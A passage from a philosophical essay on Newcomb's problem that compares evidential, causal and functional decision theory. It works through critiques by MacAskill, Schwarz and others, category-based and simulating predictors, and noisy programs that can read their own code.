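The threshold robot probably doesn't have such a core. A cosmic ray disrupts a calculation already under way, whereas sensor noise changes the input beforehand, and the program then processes the wrong number correctly. No part of the robot ever computes the program's output for the true signal, and the robot can't work it out because it has only the reading. An outside observer can define the core, but that doesn't make it something the robot decides. The core also has less influence as the signal approaches the threshold. At the threshold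 itself, noise makes each machine equally likely to choose either option, so the copy's choice doesn't depend on the core's output.

### A small part of the agent

Soares combines these repairs in a proposal about people. He separates a person from her decision algorithm, a much smaller part of her that may also operate in other people and in a predictor's reasoning. He imagines a predictor that can't foresee what someone will draw but can easily foresee that she will one-box. Her drawing may depend on her memories or the feel of the wind, but she can reduce Newcomb's problem to a simple calculation that uses neither, and the predictor only has to reproduce that calculation.

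He compares this with two people who face a stag hunt, a game in which both do best by cooperating but each loses by cooperating alone. Both can reach the same answer by the same short piece of reasoning. They would probably fail to produce identical drawings, because too much about each person would affect the result. On this account, the calculation that a person shares with the predictor controls the prediction, rather than the whole person.

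Under this proposal, a predictor might be reliable even if its model differs enormously from the person, because the small calculation ignores those differences as if they were noise. But this holds only for someone who decides by that calculation. Soares accepts that when a person is still wavering over Newcomb's problem, much more of her is involved in the choice. If her decision depends on which argument she happens to remember, the predictor has to reproduce nearly all of her, including the noise.

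Soares also argues that imperfect predictors need no special treatment. Suppose a predictor reasons correctly about an agent 95% of the time and otherwise tosses a coin, which makes it right 97.5% of the time. The rival theories combine the two cases in the same way and agree about the coin toss, so they can differ only on the case in which the predictor reasons correctly. This split fits the peeking predictor if it follows the stored reading on 80% of runs and guesses on the rest, but it doesn't fit the blind predictor, whose equally accurate forecast never follows the flicker. Soares allows that the two descriptions aren't always equivalent, and says that what matters is whether the prediction is sensitive to the choice.

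### MacAskill on predictors and algorithms

William MacAskill points out in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that most ways of predicting people do not involve running anything like their algorithm. If Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, a predictor could do better than chance by asking where someone comes from. FDT would treat this as a mere correlation and recommend two-boxing. Abram Demski suggested accepting this recommendation. MacAskill replies that the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the predictor used a simulation. This is a serious objection to FDT as an account of why people one-box, but it is weaker against the third defence, which can specify a predictor that runs a copy of the algorithm.

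He also objects that FDT's recommendation can change abruptly. If a physical process causes both a tendency to one-box and the presence of the money, FDT treats it like the lesion and recommends two-boxing. But if the process is made gradually more complex until it amounts to a predictor that reasons about the agent, at some point a tiny physical change has to switch the recommendation to one-boxing.

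A sudden change of verdict isn't a fault in itself. EDT switches from two-boxing to one-boxing when D passes 0.001, where the two acts have the same expected value, so choosing the wrong act near that point loses almost no expected value. FDT could give a similar answer if dependence came in degrees, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that errors weaken dependence without eliminating it. However, they describe degrees of reliability in systems that compute the same function. MacAskill's series requires a measure of how close a process comes to computing the function at all, and they don't supply one.

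MacAskill's deeper objection is that there may be no fact about which algorithm a physical system runs. His example is a foreign calculator that displays a minus sign wherever ours doesn't, and omits it wherever ours has one. If the sign means "negative" there too, the calculator is computing something different from ours. If it means "positive", the two calculators are doing the same sums in different notation. MacAskill thinks the choice between these descriptions is arbitrary, and that FDT's advice would be equally arbitrary when the predictor runs a simulation.

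One answer is that FDT doesn't need the two systems to be identical. Someone who supposes that our calculator displays 7336 can infer that the foreign one displays −7336, whatever the sign means. In the same way, an agent can use what its own program would do to infer what the predictor's would do, even if the two are written in different programming languages. This handles differences of notation well, but it doesn't address MacAskill's further point that, on many accounts of computation, a complicated system such as an economy may happen to match the agent's algorithm under some strange translation, and the agent would need a reason to disregard that match.

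### What the simulation sees

MacAskill's best-known case against FDT is Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The Left box contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death, and the Right box is empty but costs $100. A predictor, now dead, put the bomb in Left because a simulation of the agent took Right. The predictor is wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. According to MacAskill, FDT recommends taking Left, because an agent whose function outputs "Left" would almost certainly have found no bomb there. He thinks no plausible theory can recommend an option the agent knows is worse.

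FDT's recommendation depends on what the simulation saw, a question raised in a comment on the critique. If the simulation saw an empty Left box, it computed f(no bomb), while the agent facing the bomb computes f(bomb). Changing f(bomb) then has no effect on the forecast, so FDT can recommend taking Left when the box is empty and Right when it contains a bomb. If the simulation saw a bomb, both computed f(bomb), and FDT recommends Left. Taking Left saves $100 in nearly every case and leads to burning in one case in 10²⁴, so when FDT averages over these cases, Left comes out better unless burning is at least as bad as losing about $10²⁶.

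The case therefore isn't fully specified until MacAskill states the simulation's input, and the same is true of Newcomb's problem with a noisy agent. If he specifies that the simulation sees a bomb, his objection still applies. Defenders sometimes reply that the agent's choice saves an enormous number of other versions of the agent from paying. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* objects that we have no reason to think these other versions exist. The threshold robot's $999,000 advantage also comes from averaging over such runs, although only money is at stake there, not a life.

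### Schwarz on supposing a mathematical falsehood

If a function outputs "one-box" for an input, it does so necessarily. FDT requires the agent to suppose that the function outputs "two-box" instead, which is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Schwarz argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that nobody has a good account of how to do this. His piece includes parts of his referee's report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper.

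In a proof by contradiction, mathematicians suppose something false and accept whatever follows from it, including a contradiction. If FDT used the same method, supposing that the function returns an output it does not actually return would imply both that the opaque box is empty and that it is full. The agent could avoid this by refusing to draw some of the consequences, but its probabilities would then be incoherent, because it would be certain of elementary arithmetic while giving some probability to a claim that arithmetic rules out.

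Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they lack a satisfying theory. They reply that mathematicians can reason about what would follow if an unproven conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its denial is probably contradictory. FDT also needs answers only to narrow questions, such as how a particular prediction would change. The comparison is reasonable for a long calculation that the agent hasn't finished, but it helps less with the threshold robot, because anyone can see at once what its program does with a reading of 2.3.

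Schwarz asks whether, when we suppose a different FDT output for problem P, the output for a different problem P′ should stay the same. If it may change, FDT could recommend an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in another. If it must stay the same, two noisy readings that differ by a thousandth count as separate problems, and the forecast changes only when the copy receives exactly the same reading as the robot. The table for the threshold robot gives the consequences of several answers, but FDT doesn't determine which one to use.

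Schwarz's example Procreation raises the same issue between generations. A man believes that having children would make him miserable, and that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, he probably wouldn't exist. He prefers a miserable existence to none, so FDT recommends having children. Schwarz concludes that FDT agents in this case live much worse lives than CDT agents. His argument depends on treating the father's and son's situations as the same input, although they would differ in many details.

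Schwarz asks why the agent shouldn't instead suppose something ordinary, such as "I am the kind of agent who one-boxes in this problem". Such agents could exist, so this supposition isn't mathematically false. It also works for the threshold robot, since an engineer can easily imagine the robot with another program. But being that kind of agent means having a certain policy, so this suggestion would again turn the third defence into the second.

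### A later critique and some answers

Bentham's Bulldog argues in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* that a predictor will almost never run exactly the agent's algorithm, and that there is no fact about what a merely similar algorithm would have output if the agent's algorithm had output something else. Without such facts, FDT gives no advice even in Newcomb's problem. FDT could use the statistical correlation between the two algorithms instead, but it would then treat the smoking lesion problem as EDT does.

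Defenders reply that CDT has a similar gap, because it needs a causal graph and philosophers disagree about what makes one correct. CDT's gap seems smaller, though, because researchers can test a causal claim by changing one thing and watching another, whereas nobody can change the output of a mathematical function. Yudkowsky and Soares say that discovering these dependencies is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Programs allow a partial substitute for the causal test. If the robot and the predictor's copy load their code from the same file, an engineer can edit the file and see both change. This gives a clear answer for the copying predictor but none for a predictor that relies on a rough theory of how such robots behave.

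Another argument concerns two predictors that always agree. In the example, a gene matches people's choices 99.9% of the time. One predictor tests for the gene, and the other runs a simulation that is wrong about exactly the people whose choice doesn't match their gene. Bentham's Bulldog says FDT recommends two-boxing against the gene test and one-boxing against the simulation, although both predictors would put the same money in each box.

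One reply denies that FDT distinguishes prediction by gene from prediction by simulation. If the simulation has to match the gene even when the agent's choice doesn't, changing the agent's function doesn't change the simulation's result, and FDT recommends two-boxing in both cases. If changing the function would change the result, the two methods agree only in the cases that actually occur, and the example shows that predictors with identical records can depend on the agent in different ways. FDT is designed to account for that difference, which EDT ignores, so the example illustrates their disagreement more than it resolves it.

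The critique also describes a paradox in which someone who has been psychologically identical to you until now defects in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If you defect too, you are running the same algorithm, so you should have cooperated. If you cooperate, you are running different algorithms, so you should have defected. Noisy inputs show what is wrong with this reasoning. Two copies of the threshold robot can run the same program and still choose differently because one reads 2.3 and the other −0.4, so a difference in their choices doesn't show that they compute different functions.

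## Keeping the problem statistical and describing the predictor

Another defence keeps the ordinary idea of a decision as the act of taking one box or two. It requires only a predictor somewhat more accurate than a coin toss, and it makes the problem well posed by describing how the predictor works and what the agent knows about it.

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can give such a description, and Neal quotes three of them. Arif Ahmed calls the problem science fiction that no real person will ever face, even if the predictor is right only 90% of the time. J. L. Mackie claimed in 1977 that no conceivable situation meets everything the problem seems to require. José Luis Bermúdez isn't convinced that Mackie considered every possibility, but in 2018 he argued that none of the real-life cases philosophers had proposed was a true Newcomb problem. He challenged defenders to describe one in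 full and to explain how a rational agent could have the conditional probabilities it needs.

Even if Ahmed is right, the problem may still be well posed, because conditions can be consistent without anyone ever meeting them. Mackie directly denies that the problem is well posed. Bermúdez's challenge is especially hard to meet for a noisy program, which may have too much information about itself to have the right conditional probabilities.

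### Forecasts from categories

Neal answers with his predictor, which sorts people into categories and needs only present-day technology. It might record whether a person was born in North America, has taken a philosophy course, is under 180 cm tall and has a brain volume above 1,300 cm³. These four facts give 16 categories. A fact can help with prediction without affecting the choice. Height probably has little influence on how anyone chooses, but it is evidence of a person's sex, which might be related to the choice.

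For each category i, the predictor estimates its share of the population, wᵢ, and the proportion of its members who one-box, pᵢ. It then forecasts one-boxing for members of that category with probability gᵢ. Adding up over all the categories gives the two conditional accuracies:

r₁ = Σ wᵢpᵢgᵢ / Σ wᵢpᵢ

r₂ = Σ wᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(1 − gᵢ) / Σ wᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The predictor sets the values of gᵢ so that r₁ and r₂ are equal. In the example with two categories discussed earlier, the best equal accuracy was 77%. Neal works through two more:

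| Example | Share of population | Proportion who one-box | How often the predictor forecasts one-boxing | Accuracy for either choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three categories | 20% | 80% | Always | 70.7% |
| | 30% | 10% | Never | |
| | 50% | 70% | 63.3% of the time | |
| Two categories | 10% | 40% | 94.1% of the time | 94.1% |
| | 90% | 0% | Never | |

The last example is surprising because the predictor nearly always forecasts one-boxing for a category in which most people two-box. It does this because every one-boxer belongs to that category and it must identify 94.1% of them. It still misclassifies only about 6% of all two-boxers.

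Neal invented these percentages to illustrate the method, so they aren't evidence that real people are this predictable. To find the actual percentages, a predictor would have to see how people choose when they think the money is real, because their answers to a hypothetical question may not match what they would do. Neal suggests that an unscrupulous predictor could convince a sample of people that it already had a good record of predictions and then watch what they chose.

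The accuracy people are told may also affect how they choose. Suppose the predictor tells a sample of people that it is right 70% of the time, but it can predict their choices only 65% of the time. It then has to tell a new sample 65% and check again, repeating this until the stated accuracy matches the achievable one. Neal admits that for some populations the two might match only at 50%, where EDT and CDT agree. He thinks this is unlikely because he sees little reason for people who trust the predictor less to be harder to predict.

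Finer categories could raise accuracy, but they need more data. Twenty yes-or-no facts give more than a million categories, too many to sample one by one. Neal proposes a statistical model that assumes the facts and the choice are related only in pairs, which needs 231 parameters. The predictor could use it to sort people into a few groups by their estimated probability of one-boxing, then sample each group again in case the model was wrong.

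### A contestant who can infer the forecast

The game-show story by Viger, Hefer and Viger shows how a predictor of this kind can fail to produce a Newcomb problem. In the story, a single working parent of three plays before the philosophy student. The parent says that most people who pick one box win $1,000,000, takes only the opaque box and wins that amount.

The student's classmates scoff at this choice. When she tells the host the only question the oracle asked her, he grimaces. She reasons that the contents of the box can't change now, takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000, remarking that otherwise she would have got nothing.

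Neal thinks Viger and his co-authors, who favour one-boxing, meant to mock two-boxers. But the student learns from her classmates' scorn how philosophy students choose, so she can infer that the box is empty. For her, r₁ is 0 and r₂ is 1, and she should take the $1,000 under both EDT and CDT.

The story gives the parent no similar clue. If she doesn't know how people like her choose, her own choice can still be evidence about the forecast. So the same oracle, with the same 99% record, can create a Newcomb problem for one contestant and a trivial choice for the other. A full description of the case must include both what the oracle does and what each contestant knows about people like herself.

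### What a participant may know

If a participant knows both her category and its value of gᵢ, her conditional accuracies sum to 1, like the light-sensing robot's. But she may not know her category, especially if the predictor uses gene variants or brain volume. Her probability of being in each category is then its share of the population, so she calculates as an outside observer would, and both of her conditional accuracies equal R. This is true even if she has seen the predictor's complete table of categories, choices and forecasts.

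Neal also considers a participant who knows her category but has little idea how people in it choose. At first she treats every proportion of one-boxers from 0 to 100% as equally likely in each category. She then rules out any combination that wouldn't allow the predictor to reach its stated accuracy. Finally, she treats her own choice as evidence about her category. With two categories and a stated accuracy of 70%, the results are:

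| Share of the population in her category | Her probability that the forecast is right, whichever act she chooses | D |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.717 | 0.43 |
| 50% | 0.700 | 0.40 |
| 20% | 0.631 | 0.26 |
| 5% | 0.620 | 0.24 |

The probability is 0.7 when the categories are the same size, because nothing then distinguishes them and knowing her own doesn't help her. It is lower in a small category, because the predictor could do badly there and still reach 70% overall.

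She may also know things about herself that the predictor doesn't use, such as that she developed a headache while thinking. If a fifth of the population shares such a feature, and the predictor's two categories are equal in size, the probability falls to 0.56 and D to 0.12. The lowest D Neal calculates is for a participant whose category contains 20% of the population and who suspects from the start that most people in both categories two-box. Her conditional accuracies are 0.769 for one-boxing and 0.287 for two-boxing.

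By Neal's standard, this last case is not a Newcomb problem, because neither figure is close to 0.7. But D is still 0.056, and EDT values one-boxing at $769,000 and two-boxing at $714,000. EDT and CDT disagree whenever D is above 0.001, so Neal's requirement that both accuracies equal R is much stricter than necessary for them to disagree. Agents in his scenarios can therefore have much more self-knowledge than he claims, and the two theories will still disagree.

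Real participants know thousands of things about themselves, and no formal calculation could include them all. Neal recommends that the predictor keep its categories secret or make them narrow, so that people have less reason to think themselves unusual. He accepts that only an experiment could settle whether this would work and that nobody is likely to run one, so he claims only that such a case is easy to imagine. That is a good answer to Mackie, who thought such a case was inconceivable. It also meets Bermúdez's challenge for participants who lack the relevant self-knowledge, but it doesn't help a program that knows its own probability of one-boxing.

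### Why the choice is evidence

In these scenarios, a participant's choice is one more observation of how people like her choose. Neal calculates how much a single observation can matter in a Prisoner's Dilemma between two embezzlers, Alice and Sue. Each can leave in place a payment of $1,000,000 to the other or replace it with a payment of $1,000 to herself. Suppose Alice's beliefs are those of someone who has watched N similar embezzlers, half of whom cooperated. Her own choice adds one case to the record, so the probability that Sue cooperates differs between Alice's two acts by:

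D = 1 / (N + 1)

After ten cases, D is 0.09. EDT recommends cooperating until Alice's knowledge is equivalent to having seen about 1,000 cases, at which point one more case makes too little difference. The robot that knows its own program is like someone who has watched infinitely many cases. It already knows exactly how often it one-boxes, so another observation can't change its estimate.

Neal's "impersonal" Newcomb problem shows that an agent's ignorance can be enough to create the correlation. The predictor makes the same forecast for everyone, based on what most people in the population do. Participants know that either 80% of them one-box or 80% two-box, and they think each equally likely. A participant who considers herself typical should conclude that the majority probably chooses as she does, whichever choice she makes. Both of her conditional accuracies are therefore 0.8, and D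 is 0.6.

An observer who knows which group is larger would calculate a D of zero, because the forecast never varies. This is the reverse of Neal's example with two groups of randomising agents, where the observer finds a large D and the agents find none. EDT and CDT disagree in the impersonal problem, but the argument that one-boxers end up richer doesn't apply. The million is in everyone's opaque box or in nobody's, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers.

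Neal thinks two-boxing is rational whenever prediction relies on categories. He imagines a town of Norwegians and Italians, who differ in what they eat, what they have read and where they worship. Any of these differences might connect a person's choice with the prediction. He argues that someone who knew the exact connection would take both boxes, and that she should also do so without knowing it, because two-boxing is better whatever the connection is. Ahmed rejects a similar argument by the philosopher John Pollock, because learning the connection changes what the agent's act is evidence of. Neal and Ahmed disagree about which act is rational, but both can accept the same probabilities and payoffs, as a well-posed Newcomb problem should allow.

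### What the predictor knows that the agent doesn't

In *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, Lê Nguyên Hoang gives a general account of how ignorant the agent must be. He separates the part of an agent that forms beliefs from the part that makes decisions. The belief-forming part may know little about how the agent decides, just as a large institution may hire auditors to find out how it makes its own decisions. A predictor can know more about the agent's decisions without supernatural powers. For example, someone who has taught Newcomb's problem to generations of students may predict a new student's reaction better than the student can.

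Hoang's predictor, which has at least as much data as the agent, calculates a probability g that she will one-box and fills the box with that probability. The agent shares its prior probabilities but doesn't know g. Her own probability of one-boxing, p, is the average of the values she thinks g might have, and σ² is their variance. It measures how much she expects the extra data to move the predictor's estimate away from hers. Hoang derives two probabilities:

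Pr(box full | one-box) = p + σ²/p

Pr(box full | two-box) = p − σ²/(1 − p)

Subtracting the second from the first gives:

D = σ² / (p(1 − p))

Hoang proves that, by EDT's standard, one-boxing is at least as good as two-boxing if and only if this ratio is at least the visible sum divided by the large prize. With the usual prizes, the threshold is the familiar 0.001. If an agent thinks the predictor knows no more than she does, σ² is zero, so she should two-box. If she is unsure what she will do but thinks the predictor is almost certain, D is close to 1.

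The light-sensing robot can meet the condition if it doesn't know its whole program. Suppose the robot is in the darker room, with a true brightness of 96, and can't read its cut-off, which it thinks is equally likely to be 100 or 92. Because of the flicker, the robot one-boxes with probability 0.9 if the cut-off is 100 and 0.1 if it is 92, so its estimate of p is 0.5. The predictor has read the cut-off, so g is either 0.9 or 0.1. The variance σ² is 0.4², or 0.16, and D is 0.16/0.25 = 0.64. Before the sensor takes its reading, EDT values one-boxing at $820,000 and two-boxing at $181,000, even though the predictor knows nothing about the flicker. If the robot then learns its cut-off, σ² and D fall to zero.

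A much smaller gap in the agent's self-knowledge would be enough. When p is 0.5, D exceeds 0.001 if the standard deviation of g is more than about 1.6 percentage points. Hoang also proves that giving the predictor more data never reduces σ², though the extra data can increase σ² only if they bear on the choice. For example, knowing the position of every brick in the building would not help the predictor if the robot knew its own program and the bricks had no connection with the flicker.

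If the agent has all the predictor's data, she knows g. Hoang finds that she should then two-box, as long as the predictor's random draw is independent of her choice. The philosophy student is close to this position. He leaves open the case in which the agent and the predictor each know things the other doesn't, but he expects the same general pattern. Neal's calculations partly cover that case, because his participants have private knowledge about themselves and D remains positive.

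### Hidden variables in quantum physics

Quantum physics provides correlations that come from experiments instead of a story about a predictor. In *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem*, Cavalcanti compares CDT with local hidden-variable theories, which suppose that particles have properties left out of the quantum description that explain why measurements on distant particles match.

The comparison depends on how CDT calculates probabilities. A CDT agent considers every complete hypothesis about how the outcomes depend on its act. It weights each hypothesis by the probability it assigned before considering the act, while an EDT agent uses the probability conditional on the act. Given a hypothesis, the CDT agent assumes that anything outside its influence is independent of its act.

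Local hidden-variable theories make the same assumption about two experimenters who are far apart. Let A and B be what they choose to measure, a and b their results, and λ the hidden variables. The theories require that:

Pr(a and b | A, B) = Σ Pr(λ) × Pr(a | A, λ) × Pr(b | B, λ), summed over all values of λ

In 1964, the physicist John Bell proved that no formula of this kind can reproduce all the predictions of quantum mechanics for entangled particles, meaning particles that share a single quantum state. Cavalcanti argues that CDT agents who give any credence to certain causal accounts of quantum phenomena must therefore bet against quantum mechanics in some games that experimenters could stage, no matter how much evidence they have. He concludes that either CDT is wrong or its advice depends on which causal account of quantum mechanics is true.

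In this calculation the agent has only a probability for each value of λ, so it can't infer the distant result from a known common cause, as the philosophy student did. The correlation is still definite, because quantum mechanics predicts it and experimenters can measure it. The analogy with Newcomb's problem isn't complete, since the agent is betting on the results of measurements and nobody has forecast its choice. But the example shows that EDT and CDT can disagree about a precisely described physical situation even if the agent can't know what explains the correlation.

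A robot's noise could come from a similar set-up, in which the flicker is the result of measuring one of two entangled particles. A predictor that had already made the same measurement on the other particle could, in the ideal case, know the flicker in advance. The robot could then know its whole program and still treat its choice as evidence about the forecast.

### An agent that may be the simulation

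Neal doesn't think a predictor could ever be right about people 99.99% of the time by using categories. He argues that such accuracy would require scanning a person's brain in detail and simulating her thoughts and surroundings before she finished deliberating. As in his case with three simulations, a participant who knew how the predictor worked couldn't tell whether she was the real person or a simulation.

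This uncertainty changes CDT's advice. If she is the real participant, one-boxing costs her $1,000. If she is the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real person's box. She thinks each equally likely and wants the real person to do well, so the expected gain from one-boxing is:

1/2 × $1,000,000 − 1/2 × $1,000 = $499,500

CDT therefore recommends one-boxing. EDT does too, with an expected gain of $999,000 × R. When R is close to 1, this is about twice the CDT figure, because under EDT her choice also counts as evidence that her other self will choose the same way.

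The result depends on whether the simulation cares about the real participant. If it didn't, it would have no stake in what the box contained. The participant would then decide as if she were real, and EDT and CDT would disagree as usual. Neal thinks such indifference would be bizarre in a simulated person who has nearly the same thoughts as the real one and can never be sure that she isn't the real one. Whether a program would be indifferent depends on what its designer programmed it to maximise.

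CDT's calculation also holds for the robot and a copy with its own independent flicker, provided neither machine can tell which it is. EDT gives the same figure of $499,500 if the machine knows its program, because its choice is then no evidence of what the other machine does. So both theories now favor one-boxing against a copying predictor, where EDT had recommended two-boxing. But if, for example, the real sensor reported fractions and the copy received only whole numbers, the robot would know it was real and would two-box again.

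This may no longer be Newcomb's problem. Neal acknowledges that the participant can't be confident that the box is already full or empty when she chooses, as the standard problem requires. If that disqualifies the case, he says, a Newcomb problem with near-perfect prediction is impossible. If the case counts, its payoffs are definite but EDT and CDT agree. Neal also concludes that if near-perfect prediction always involves simulation, the strong appeal of one-boxing against such a predictor doesn't support EDT, because CDT also recommends one-boxing.

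That conclusion is weaker for programs than for people. A predictor can be certain what a one-line program will do by reading it, and a programmer can sometimes prove what a longer program will do without running it. The predictor then has near-perfect accuracy without creating anything the program might mistake itself for. EDT and CDT can still disagree in these cases, as long as the program hasn't worked out its own choice.

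### Programs that can read their own code

Neal finds the case of AI participants interesting, but he isn't sure that the right decision for an AI would be the right one for a person. One difficulty is whether an AI and an exact duplicate running on another computer are two conscious beings or one. He asks whether a machine that performs every operation twice to catch errors would also contain two. He also asks whether one being would become two if their environments had a barely visible difference in colour, which had a tiny chance of changing the choice. Such a difference is a very small amount of input noise.

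The number of beings may not affect CDT's advice. If there are two, each expects to gain $499,500 by one-boxing. If there is only one, its choice determines both the forecast and the act, and one-boxing gains $999,000. CDT recommends one-boxing in both cases, provided the program aims to increase the real payout.

A program's access to its own code becomes a more serious difficulty when the program knows that it isn't a simulation. Eells argued that a rational person who knows her own beliefs and desires learns nothing more about the earlier cause of her choice by making it, so EDT would recommend two-boxing. Neal replies that this works only if everyone reasons perfectly. Otherwise a common cause might affect which decision rule a person follows, and she could learn something from her choice that she couldn't learn from her beliefs and desires. But a program that can read its own code also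 knows its decision rule, so Neal's reply doesn't apply to it.

Ahmed's point about the Prisoner's Dilemma does help. Even if Alice knows her beliefs, desires and inclinations, she doesn't yet know which choice they will lead to, and she can find out only by deciding. The same is true of a program that has its complete code but hasn't finished running it.

Suppose a program has to finish a long calculation to determine its own cut-off, and until then assigns equal probability to 100 and 92. If it can treat this uncertainty like any other, D is 0.64, the same as for the robot that couldn't read its cut-off. D falls to zero when the calculation ends. That would settle the choice of a program without noise, but here the flicker is still to come, so either act remains possible. EDT therefore recommends one-boxing if the program evaluates its options before the calculation ends, and two-boxing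 if it evaluates them between then and the sensor reading. For a noisy program, a complete description of the problem has to state when the program evaluates its options, as well as how the predictor works.
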